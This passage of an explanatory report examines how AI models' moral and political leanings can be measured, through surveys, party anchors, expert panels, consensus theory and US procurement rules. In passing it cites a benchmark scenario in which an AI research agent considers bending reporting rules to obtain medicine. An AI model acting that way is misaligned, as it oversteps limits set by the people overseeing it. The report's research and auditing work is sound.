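That seems too strong, because the human figure shows how much ten different people disagree, while the model's figure shows how much one model varies. A person who answered the same question 20 times would probably also give the same answer nearly every time. The team had also told models to recommend exactly one action, because most models otherwise tended to say that both were possible. A fairer comparison uses one reply from each of ten models from different families. Even on the dilemmas that divided people evenly, at least 83% of those replies agreed on average.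 A user who asks another assistant for a second opinion will therefore usually get the same answer.

Another analysis covered the dilemmas on which at least eight of the ten people agreed. Small models often did little better than chance. The best models nearly always matched a unanimous verdict, but some of them went against the majority in 15–20% of the dilemmas where agreement was weaker. In one dilemma, the user managed a team that was panicking about layoffs, and the user was just as frightened. Nine of the ten people advised hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it. In another, the user had five minutes to buy a trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings. Grok 4 advised booking the trip, although all ten people had advised waiting.

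Ten people are too few to show what the public thinks about any single dilemma. If the public is evenly split, the share among ten raters has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 percentage points, and at least eight of the ten will agree by chance 11% of the time. The public may therefore be divided on some of the "consensus" dilemmas, and a model that disagrees with the raters on those has not failed. A hundred raters would reduce the standard error to five points. The small sample casts less doubt on the finding that models agree too much, because when ten people are drawn from an evenly split public, the larger camp averages 62% of them, far below the models' 83%.

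The study also asked models to rate their own agreement with the recommendations. All the models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time when people were divided.

In Google's data, models came closer to people as agreement among people grew. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) found the reverse in online relationship advice, where it compared models with the top-voted human comments. Models advised leaving a partner less often than the comments did, by 0.17 on posts where at least half of the comments advised it and by 0.34 where at least 80% did. People who choose to comment on strangers' relationships are not a representative sample of the public, and voting may reward blunt advice. The models' caution could be a fault, especially where the post describes abuse, or a sensible response to hearing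 only one side of a story.

Even a model that matched people's verdicts might not share their reasons. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that when people disagree about a moral dilemma, models rely on a narrower set of values than people do.

### Swedish parties as an anchor

Political parties can serve as anchors too. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) covers 107 policy proposals, which the team had six models write about in Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and social media captions, and worded each request in a neutral, a positive and a negative way, producing about 148,000 texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the texts into five grades, which the team scored from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against).

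For 97 of the proposals, online voting guides gave the positions of all eight parties in parliament, coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The distance between a model and a party is

D = (1/97) Σ |bᵢ − pᵢ|

where bᵢ is the model's average score on proposal i under the neutral wording and pᵢ is the party's position. On a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 25 neutral ones and 37 against, for an average of −0.46. That is 1.54 from the Social Democrats' −2 and 2.46 from the Greens' +2.

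Across all 97 proposals, every model was closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52. Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics.

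The scale makes that middle hard to interpret, because a neutral text scores 0, a score no party can receive. If a model wrote neutrally about everything, its distance from each party would be the average strength of that party's positions. It would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party stood for. This matters most for GPT, which wrote mainly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Its distances from the eight parties all lie between 1.52 and 1.78.

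The neutral wording may also have made the models more likely to support the proposals. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which a model that follows the request would answer with arguments in favour. Under this wording, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. A party that agrees with many of the proposals could therefore look close to the models just because the models argued for what the request implied.

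Comparisons between models are more reliable, since all six received the same requests. Grok opposed a third legal gender, while the other models supported it on average. Grok also supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act much more strongly than the others (+1.92 versus +0.79). A tendency to agree with proposals cannot explain both results. The team had not yet finished checking the grader's work against human coders.

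Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study, all the models leaned towards the Democrats. So whether a model looks left-leaning or centrist can depend on which country's parties it is compared with.

### Survey scales that shift between countries

Comparing a model with several countries is also difficult because the same survey answer may not mean the same thing in each one. Researchers use the World Values Survey to place countries on two scales, one from sacred to secular values and the other from obedience to "emancipative" values such as autonomy and equality. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 224 scenarios based on these scales for *GYROval* and gave them to 20 models. Both options in each scenario are legitimate, and a model's score is the share of its choices at the secular or emancipative end.

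However, *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) showed that the survey's own emancipative scale is not equivalent across countries. A simple equation shows what can go wrong:

average answer = τ + λθ

Here θ is a country's position on the value, λ is how strongly answers reflect it, and τ is the average answer when θ is 0. Suppose two countries both have a θ of 0, but differences in translation or custom make τ equal to 5 in one and 6 in the other. A model that answers 6 will seem to share the second country's values and not the first's, even though both countries have the same values.

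Researchers dispute how much this matters. Christian Welzel, the political scientist who created the index, and his colleagues argue that it can be useful if countries' scores are linked to outcomes such as democracy, even if the items don't fit together among individuals. Other researchers reply that ignoring the problem distorts conclusions. Welzel's defence seems weaker for a language model, which has no elections or institutions for its score to predict.

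Didenko and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios, so they cannot say which country a model resembles. They found that the ranking of models was more consistent than expected by chance across roles, topics, languages and sampling settings, but the scores varied considerably. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time when acting for a user, 67% when advising and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour. If 62% of a population chose that option, the models would appear more traditional than that population when acting for a user but less traditional when advising.

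### From "most people think so" to "the model should"

A sound survey might show that 60% of the public favour legalising assisted dying. An auditor who concludes from this that Model A should favour it too is assuming that a model should say what most people in that population think.

The right population to compare with isn't obvious. The law would apply to everyone in England and Wales, but Model A will mostly talk to patients and carers, and doctors would have to carry the law out. If 60% of the public and 45% of doctors were in favour, whether a majority supported the law would depend on the group chosen, and neither result would be a reason to choose one group over the other.

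Majorities can also wrong minorities. Gallup polls found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. In 1958, a model's advice to a mixed couple that their marriage was wrong would have matched majority opinion, but that would not have made the advice any better.

As those polls show, a model can also stop matching public opinion because opinion changes while the model stays the same. Models may cause some of that change in opinion. Stray describes a 2024 experiment in which talking about politics with several models shifted participants' voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. If many people consult models before they answer a survey, the survey becomes a less independent check on those models.

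It is also unclear whether an adviser should mirror public opinion at all. In the Iceland dilemma, waiting is good advice because the user hasn't checked their savings, and the ten people's agreement is at most a sign that such a reason exists. Where assisted dying is legal, a patient deciding whether to apply needs advice that fits her illness and her own values, and she would learn little about either from the views of 60% of strangers. The Google team warns that one model advising millions of people can push them all the same way on questions that divide them, though it does not argue that assistants should draw their advice at random from the range of public opinion. An assistant can avoid much of this difficulty by explaining both options, unless the user insists on a recommendation.

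### The democratic reply

A defender of population anchors can answer that somebody's values will shape the model anyway. If the public's views don't set the standard, a developer's or an official's views will, and the public has less control over those. Stray makes a modest version of this argument, accepting that equal approval won't always give an ideal result but calling it "an essential democratic default" when nobody has more specific knowledge.

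Equal approval also partly answers the objection about minorities, because it gives a side with 10% of the population the same weight as a side with 90%. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* acknowledges the criticism that treating unequal groups equally can preserve the imbalance between them. It responds that the smaller side already gets more than its proportional weight, and that openly favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information. People also often disagree about which side has more power.

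Someone still has to decide which views count as sides. The paper suggests a rule that guarantees representation to every like-minded group making up at least 1/k of the population when a reply presents k positions. With two positions, the guarantee covers only groups of 50% or more, so the 40% who want to keep the ban could be left out. A third position lowers the threshold to 33%, which guarantees them a place. A group of 12% who wanted assisted dying with no time limit would be guaranteed a place only in a reply with nine positions, and few patients would want to read one that long.

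People can also approve of false statements. The paper suggests that misleading arguments will lose approval from the other side, which would push models towards accuracy, but it leaves testing this to future research.

The democratic reply is strongest when a public body's assistant explains a political dispute, since people on both sides pay for the service and depend on it. It is a weaker reason to base personal advice on public opinion. It also does not justify letting a majority decide what a minority is entitled to, since democracies protect some rights from majority votes.

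### Reporting a distance from the public

An anchor lets auditors describe how far a model is from a named population on a given date, provided that they say how they counted the replies. When members of the public asked for its view, Model A favoured legalisation in 30% of replies, opposed it in 10% and took no side in 60%. If the auditors leave out the replies that took no side, the model favours legalisation 75% of the time, 15 points more than the public's 60%. If they count each of those replies as half a yes, the model scores 60% and matches the public.

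Claims about which model is closer to the public also depend on the survey's margin of error, which is about three points either way for 1,000 people. Suppose the survey finds that 60% of the public say yes to another question, and that 55% of Model A's replies and 66% of Model B's are yes. Model A looks closer to the public, but Model B would be closer if the true figure were 61%.

A contract that requires a model's answers to match a population's views would have to specify the population, the survey date, how responses are counted and how far the model may differ. The health service could instead require that supporters and opponents of legalisation each give Model A's explanations of the debate an average approval score of at least 0.65, with the two averages no more than 0.10 apart. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the auditors would need about 280 raters on each side to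 measure the difference to within 0.05.

A normative claim needs the premise that the model ought to match the population, or win its approval, on the requests in question. The health service might adopt equal approval as the standard for explanations of the bill, but reject matching public opinion as the standard when a dying woman asks what Model A would do in her place.

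## Expert judgement and agreement among judges

A survey can show what the public thinks of Model A's replies, but most people have never cared for a dying patient or read an Act of Parliament. An auditor can also ask people with relevant expertise, such as palliative care doctors, lawyers and moral philosophers. A lawyer can say whether Model A described the law correctly, but it is less clear that anyone is an expert on whether Model A should tell a dying woman what it would do in her place.

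### Rating alone and rating in rounds

In the simplest design, experts rate a reply independently. Suppose twelve experts read Model A's reply to the dying woman, without knowing which model wrote it or what the other experts think, and rate how acceptable it is from 1 to 5. Six give it a 2 and six give it a 5. Nobody gave the average rating of 3.5, so the auditor should report the split as well.

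In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, an organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for the most senior person to dominate. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest in the first round and about twice the lowest in the last, though nobody could check whether the final range was right.

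Experts may converge because they have heard a good argument or because they have seen the average rating. Suppose twelve experts form two camps whose ratings are 3 points apart, with an overall average of 3.5. If each expert moves halfway to the average in every round, the gap shrinks to 1.5 points and then to 0.75. The average stays at 3.5, and the panel looks more certain even though no one has learned anything about the question. Around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant tested whether reported group opinion sways ratings, in a Delphi study of goals for a school of education. They falsely told participants that a low-rated item was popular, and its rating rose to well above average.

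Conformity can distort both forecasts and value ratings, but only forecasts can later be checked against events. An auditor who uses Delphi for value questions should therefore keep the first-round ratings and ask judges to explain each change. An explanation such as "I hadn't considered that she might read this as encouragement" is more informative than an unexplained move from 5 to 4.

### Experts with a track record

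The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give better experts more weight. Before the real questions, each expert answers "seed" questions whose answers the analyst already knows. For each, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 seed questions about one true answer should fall below the range, one above it, and nine within it on either side of the middle estimate.

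The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert who gets exactly the expected pattern scores 1. If five true answers fall below an expert's ranges, five above and five in each half, the expert scores about 0.0001, because the ranges were far too narrow. Cooke multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, since an expert can be well calibrated while giving very wide ones. The product is the expert's weight, except that experts with very poor calibration get a weight of zero. On questions not used to set the weights, weighting experts this way has mostly done better than weighting them equally.

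An auditor could use Cooke's method to forecast how many people would apply for an assisted death in a law's first five years. The seed questions, whose answers are already known, could come from places that allow it. But there is no known answer to how much a patient's freedom should count against the risk of pressure from relatives, so no seed question can test experts on that. The auditor might reuse the experts' weights from the forecasting questions, but a good record there shows only that an expert forecasts well, and a supporter and an opponent of legalisation could have equally good records.

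### Recovering a key from agreement

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask people about local beliefs without knowing the answers. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed using the pattern of agreement among respondents to estimate both the answers and how well each person knows them. This approach is called cultural consensus theory, and Batchelder and Romney (1988) called it "test theory without an answer key".

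The theory assumes that the same answer key applies to every judge, that judges answer independently, and that a given judge is equally likely to know the answer to each question. A judge's competence, D, is the probability that the judge knows an answer. On a true-false question, a judge who doesn't know guesses and is right half the time, so the chance of a correct answer is D + (1 − D)/2, or (1 + D)/2. Judges with competences of 0.8 and 0.6 are therefore right 90% and 80% of the time.

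Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. In general, the agreement rate m is

m = (1 + D₁)/2 · (1 + D₂)/2 + (1 − D₁)/2 · (1 − D₂)/2 = (1 + D₁D₂)/2

which rearranges to

2m − 1 = D₁D₂

The left side is agreement corrected for guessing, since it is zero when two judges agree half the time. Here it is 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48, which equals 0.8 × 0.6. The auditor can observe the agreement without knowing any correct answers.

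The agreement between two judges gives only the product of their competences, but adding a third judge allows each competence to be calculated. If the third has a competence of 0.5, the corrected agreements are 0.48 (first and second), 0.40 (first and third) and 0.30 (second and third), and the first judge's competence is √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30), or 0.8. Twelve judges form 66 pairs, so software estimates the twelve competences that best fit all 66 agreements.

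The competences then determine how much each vote counts. The three judges' odds of being right are 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and 3 to 1. If the first says "true" and the other two say "false", the odds favour "false" by 4 × 3 to 9, or 12 to 9. If the third judge's competence were only 0.2, that judge's odds would be 1.5 to 1, and the combined odds would favour "true" by 9 to 4 × 1.5, or 9 to 6.

Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students who answered 40 general knowledge questions. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with estimates based on the real answer key. The method recovered the correct answer to every question but one, which it missed because most of the students thought an actor called Burton starred in *Spartacus*. Four of the students, two strong and two weak, were enough to recover 37 of the 40 answers.

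### Does the panel share one key?

Before using the recovered answer key, the auditor has to check that the judges share one. The auditor can do this by applying factor analysis, used earlier to find hidden quantities behind models' scores, to the agreement among judges. An eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern of agreement a factor explains. Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) give the usual rule in *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*: the first eigenvalue should be more than three times the second, and every judge should have a positive loading on the first factor. A positive loading means that the judge broadly agrees with the shared answers. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016) offer an alternative to the ratio in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*.

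The students' first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five. When 24 people in Guatemala sorted 27 diseases as contagious or not, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second explained 8%. When 23 people sorted the diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and eleven people had negative loadings. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people did not share a set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies, so there was no answer key to recover.

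The theory was meant for questions that have an answer key the researcher doesn't know. Romney and colleagues exclude "idiosyncratic preferences", and Batchelder and Romney say that subjective questions without a single key need methods that sort people into groups. An auditor who applies the theory to assisted dying therefore relies on the check to detect that no key exists, but the check can fail.

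Suppose ten judges split into two camps of five, each with its own answer key. Every judge has a competence of 0.8 on their camp's key, so the corrected agreement within a camp is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The result of the check depends on how many questions the two camps answer in opposite ways.

| Questions on which the camps' keys differ | Corrected agreement between camps | First eigenvalue ÷ second | Result of the check |
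|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 9 | Passes |
| 20% | 0.38 | 4 | Passes |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | Fails |
| 100% | −0.64 | No second factor | Fails because five loadings are negative |

Ignoring noise, the ratio is (1 − q)/q, where q is the share of questions on which the keys differ. Two equal camps therefore pass whenever they differ on fewer than a quarter of the questions. For example, a panel might answer 40 questions about Model A's replies, 32 about accuracy and clarity and eight about whether it should have taken a side. The panel could agree on the 32, split evenly on the other eight and still pass with a ratio of 4. The auditor would then report a consensus even though the panel was split on the only questions about values. Running the check on those eight alone would reveal the split.

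Small camps are even easier to miss. If two of the ten judges differ from the other eight on 45% of the questions, the ratio is still about 4. On value questions, the method's "competence" score measures agreement with the majority, so the eight score 0.8 and the two score about 0.1, even though the two follow their own answer key just as closely.

### A consensus about evil spirits

Sibley and colleagues asked 149 people in rural Bangladesh 234 questions about bleeding after childbirth, a leading cause of mothers' deaths. They fitted the model to the 135 who were mothers, relatives, neighbours or traditional birth attendants. This group passed the check easily, with a ratio above five and no negative loadings. Most of the group (82%) also believed that evil spirits cause life-threatening bleeding.

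None of the 14 doctors, nurses and other trained attendants blamed spirits for such bleeding. Nearly all of them said that a retained placenta can cause forceful bleeding, compared with only about a third of people in the other groups. Passing the check had shown that the 135 people shared a belief, but it had not shown that the belief was true. In a related paper, *When there is more than one answer key*, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008) identified two sets of answers, one associated with traditional attendants and one with trained attendants.

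Newer models can estimate several answer keys at once. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) developed one that sorts judges into groups while estimating each group's answers, and *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends this work. For assisted dying, such a model might return one key that favours legalisation and another that opposes it. That would describe the disagreement well, but the auditor would still have no basis for marking Model A against either key, whereas in Bangladesh medical evidence about bleeding could determine which key to use.

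AI models can also serve as judges, and their agreement needs the same caution. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) asked ten models to answer a values survey as people from ten countries would, and compared the models' consensus with that of real respondents. On science and technology, the models' consensus answers matched people's on fewer than half of the questions, yet the models agreed with one another more than people did. On happiness in the less ethnically diverse countries, the models agreed with one another less than people did. Each model answered under six prompts, so some of the measured agreement may be between answers from the same model.

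### How to score a test of emotional intelligence

Psychologists have already debated whether a crowd or a panel of experts should supply the answer key when a test lacks one. Some tests of emotional intelligence ask which emotion a face shows, or how well an action would calm an angry friend. Under consensus scoring, the score for each answer is the share of people who chose it, so an option that 60% chose scores 0.60. Expert scoring instead uses the share of experts on a panel who chose it.

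In 2003, John Mayer, Peter Salovey and colleagues compared two answer keys for their test of emotional intelligence, the best-known test of its kind. One key came from 21 researchers on emotion and the other from 2,112 members of the public. The two groups largely preferred the same answers, with a correlation of about 0.9. The experts agreed more with one another than the public did, especially about faces, where research gives clearer answers. Peter Legree and colleagues reported correlations of 0.72 to 0.95 between expert and crowd keys in several other fields.

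In 2001, Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews found that the two scoring methods gave contradictory results on an earlier version of the test. Women scored higher under the consensus key, and men scored higher under the expert key. Two of the test's own authors supplied the expert key for that version, which may explain why a later panel of 21 agreed more closely with the public.

Critics also objected that consensus scoring cannot identify people who judge better than the crowd. If most people misread a subtle expression, it rewards the mistake and penalises anyone who reads the expression correctly, just as it would have penalised the students who knew that Burton wasn't in *Spartacus*. High agreement between experts and the public doesn't answer this objection, because both groups may make the same mistake. Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts later based a scoring key on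 a theory of which situations cause which emotions instead. Such a key is only as good as the theory, but researchers can test the theory separately.

For the health service too, the choice of scoring key may decide who scores higher, even when two keys agree on most items. A better key for faces is at least possible, because the person photographed did feel something. The health service is worse placed than the psychologists because people who disagree about assisted dying have no accepted theory from which to derive a key.

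### 53 experts write 23,018 criteria

Some AI researchers have asked experts to specify what good reasoning about a dilemma should include, without deciding how to resolve it. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, 64% with doctorates. More than half were from the United States and 74% were men. These experts wrote criteria for 1,000 scenarios, which range from whether to eat a friend's unappetising meal to whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

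Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, with weights from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically harmful one. The criteria cover identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, weighing the considerations logically, helping the user, and avoiding harmful advice. A second expert reviewed each list. A model then decided whether each response met each criterion. When two experts made the same judgements on a sample, their Cohen's kappa was 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The team chose a grading model that was slightly less accurate than the best one but about 80 times cheaper.

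On average, the reasoning of 14 models from 2025 satisfied 81% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 48% of those on weighing considerations logically. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 27% of the logic criteria, though this may understate the quality of its reasoning because the team often had only a summary of what commercial models wrote. Scores were almost uncorrelated with results in mathematics or coding. The smallest model in a family sometimes did best, possibly because it wrote out more of its steps.

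In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the experts' criteria caused much of the shortfall. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include and not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked the 11,450 public criteria against this rule and proposed rewrites, which another model reviewed. This process changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models' final answers then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

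Part of that rise was inevitable, since more general criteria are easier to meet, and models both proposed and approved the changes. Both versions of the test also barely separate strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 69.7 on the original criteria and 89.0 on the rewritten ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.0 and 90.2. Still, the study showed that many of the original criteria demanded a particular way of making a point, so it is hard to treat a missed criterion as a failure of reasoning.

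Zhu and Lazar also had models write their own lists of criteria. Three leading models covered 84–89% of the experts' points, and four small models covered nearly as many (81–86%), so listing considerations seems to be the easy part of moral reasoning. In 100 scenarios, the models' lists contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts' lists. Most of the extra points concerned framing and practical steps. Models and experts had similar numbers of unique points about consequences and about the duties of a role.

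### Good reasoning for either answer

Judges can grade a reply's reasoning instead of marking its conclusion right or wrong. If a reply argues that the law on assisted dying should change, they can check whether it acknowledges that a six-month prognosis is uncertain, answers the main objection and reaches a conclusion that follows from its premises. People on both sides can want all of these, so this is an attractive way to grade answers to contested questions.

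Chiu and colleagues tested whether their criteria were neutral between conclusions. For 30 scenarios, one group of experts wrote a high-quality case for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group wrote one for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, and chance could easily explain the difference.

However, this comparison would miss a serious kind of bias. Suppose the criteria strongly favour one conclusion in every scenario. Random assignment puts the favoured conclusion in each group about half the time, so the group averages would still be nearly equal. To find the bias, an auditor should look at the size of the gap between the two essays within each scenario, regardless of which scored higher. Readers should also interpret the scale with caution, since careful essays by experts earned only a little over half of the available credit.

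The weights in a rubric can tacitly favour one conclusion. Suppose a rubric for assisted dying gives 3 points each for discussing personal choice and unbearable suffering, and 2 points each for discussing pressure from relatives and doctors' consciences. A one-sided essay for legalisation that covers its two points gets 6 out of 10, while an equally good essay for the ban gets 4. The result depends on the values of whoever set the weights, as it does with rubrics that set an ideal band for a trait. Supporters and opponents could write the criteria together and give their strongest considerations equal weight. Experts can check a reply for factual errors and contradictions without settling any weights, though Zhu and Lazar note that current rubrics do not properly test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning.

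### Are there moral experts?

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that there are moral experts. He reasoned that people who can spot a bad argument, understand moral concepts and have time to gather facts and think should reach sound moral conclusions more often than people without these advantages. We accept the same reasoning about most other difficult subjects.

But people with all these advantages still disagree about which moral theory is right. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 37% favoured theories based on virtue, 32% theories based on duty and 31% theories based on consequences. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. An auditor who marks a model down for such order effects therefore can't assume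 that the model's judges are free of them.

Critics concerned with method think the lack of a track record is the deeper problem. People can check whether a surgeon's patients recover, but to find a reliable moral expert they have to judge the expert's moral conclusions, which is what they wanted help with. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 experiment by Danica Dillion and colleagues in which an AI model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Such ratings can't replace a track record, because they show only whose advice sounds wise to readers.

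Experts can contribute more than another viewpoint. A philosopher who points out that a reply confuses refusing treatment with asking for help to die has found a mistake that both sides can recognise. A palliative care doctor who has watched families put pressure on patients has information that most people lack. Such expertise improves the reasons that judges can consider, and outsiders can check much of it. The case for deferring to experts is weakest on how to weigh freedom against protection in the end, because experts who accept the same facts and arguments still disagree about that.

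Someone who believes in moral facts could still count agreement among experts as evidence, but philosophers often share teachers and reading lists, so their judgements may not be independent. A panel split six to six provides almost no evidence about which answer is right.

### Reporting a panel's judgement

Expert judgement can be strong evidence for descriptive claims about subjects the experts know. For example, two lawyers can independently check whether Model A's replies state the law correctly. If nearly every reply passes, the lawyers may often agree by chance, so the auditor should report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, along with the raw agreement rate.

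For a comparison with Model B, the same experts should rate both models' replies in random order without knowing which model wrote each one. The auditor should also report the results for supporters and opponents of legalisation separately, because the mix of judges can affect which model scores higher.

A contract can appoint experts to decide whether a model's replies comply with it. For example, the contract might define a reply as breaching the ban on stating a view if at least eight of twelve named reviewers independently judge that it does. Their verdict settles compliance because the parties agreed that it would. If reviewers often split six to six, the clause is probably too vague and the parties should rewrite it.

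"Nine of twelve reviewers found the reply to the dying woman acceptable" describes the panel's judgement. To conclude that the reply is acceptable, the health service has to add the premise that it will defer to this panel on this question. It should say who chose the members and publish the three dissenters' reasons, since a reader may find those reasons more convincing than the vote.

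## What regulators ask to have measured

A panel's verdict determines whether Model A complies only if a rule gives the panel that authority. Most government rules so far don't specify who judges, which requests to test with or how many failures to allow. China's standard specifies most of this, but the American rules specify almost none of it.

### Two principles for American government purchases

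In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". That December, Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, turned it into purchasing rules in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo directs federal agencies to write two principles into their contracts for language models.

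Under the "truth-seeking" principle, a model must answer factual requests truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The rules cover any language model an agency buys, whatever its intended use, but exempt national security systems and models under a free open-source licence. They lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

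The vendor has to satisfy the agency, but there is no pass mark for anything the vendor provides. Every vendor supplies at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guides for users and a way to report bad outputs. None of these has to include a measurement of political leaning. An agency that wants more, perhaps because the public will use the model, can ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests (Vought's example is prompt pairs on political topics). It can also ask for tools that compare outputs across models.

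| Wording in the memo | Kind of claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful on factual requests | Conformity, with an ordinary answer key | Factual questions that experts have checked |
| Acknowledges uncertainty | Conformity, once someone has sorted settled questions from open ones | The model's stated confidence on each sort |
| Neutral, nonpartisan tool | Conformity, once the agency has chosen topics and a tolerable failure rate | Mirrored prompts, or approval ratings from both sides |
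| No intentional encoding of judgements | Conformity of the developer's conduct | Training records, system prompts, instructions to the people who rated replies |

Agencies also had to set up a process for staff to report outputs that break the principles. These reports help find examples, but they can't show how often a model leans, because people mostly report answers that annoy them.

The penalty depends on how the vendor responds to a breach, not on a score. Vought tells agencies to make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, which lets agencies terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach they have identified.

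### Outputs don't reveal intent

Suppose two models each favour legalising assisted dying in 30% of their replies and oppose it in 10%. One developer told the people who rated training replies to prefer those in favour of legalisation. The other never considered the subject, and its model picked up the leaning from web text. Consistency checks, mirrored prompts, trait scores, rankings and surveys could all give identical results for the two models, even though only the first developer intentionally encoded a judgement.

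A test of outputs can also make the opposite error and miss an operator's attempt to encode an ideology. When Einwiller and colleagues told YandexGPT in a hidden system prompt to push authoritarian views, its average score didn't change, so the test would have missed an operator who did the same thing in earnest.

Comparing a model before and after a stage of training comes closer to establishing intent, because it can show when a leaning appeared. But training also has unintended effects. A developer who rewards frank answers may get a model that takes sides more often, and on some topics mostly the same side. An agency needs documents or testimony to establish intent. The enhanced disclosures let it request some of this evidence, but it will usually depend on the vendor to hand over evidence against itself.

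### The Energy Department's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff dated 8 May, contains a clause for them to insert in contracts where AI is a predominant part of the purchase. For now, this excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run the national laboratories.

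The clause fixes the problem of intent, perhaps by accident. The contractor promises that, by default, the system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." An auditor can test this because it concerns what the model does, regardless of what its developer intended. The clause is also stricter than the memo, since a developer would now be in breach even if its model had picked up a leaning from the web.

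However, the clause is too broad if read literally. A model disfavours a viewpoint when it tells users that vaccines don't cause autism, but the same contract requires it to give factual, grounded answers. The clause doesn't specify who should decide which disputes the evidence has settled.

The duty to be neutral does not apply when a user explicitly requests a particular perspective, and this exception is also ambiguous in Model A's case. A student who wants a speech for legalisation has clearly made such a request. A carer who asks how Model A would vote has asked for a view, but not for either side's. A split of 30% to 10% looks like a breach if her question counts as default use, but it may be allowed if the question counts as a request for a perspective.

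The letter's guidance to staff gives prompt pairs and monitoring for drift as examples of "independent testing". But under the clause, the contractor itself must evaluate the system for bias (using prompt pairs "where feasible"), re-verify compliance every year and give the department a summary on request. The clause is unclear about who writes the questions, because it refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

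The obvious criticism is that vendors evaluate their own models and could influence the results without cheating. Meyer and colleagues showed that the choice of questionnaire items can make the same model look cautious or reckless, and in Anthropic's political test the choice of grader changed Llama 4's result. A vendor with two defensible graders has an incentive to report the more favorable result.

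The arrangement has some merit, because the vendor knows the system best and few contracting offices employ anyone who could design such a test. The department can also approve the test suites, log the system's interactions, demand corrections at no cost, withhold payment and suspend individual functions. But it will struggle to use those powers if its only evidence comes from the contractor. With little effort, the department could write a few hundred prompt pairs, keep them secret and run them on the delivered system. The clause neither prevents nor requires this.

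Solicitations under the letter should also state minimum thresholds for accuracy, but for bias they need only a plan for testing and mitigation. The department therefore leaves it to others to choose a bias threshold, which is harder to set.

### Promises to users and the Federal Trade Commission

Purchasing rules bind only companies that sell to the government. The Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is a proposal published in July. It would apply to the rest of the American market through section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices.

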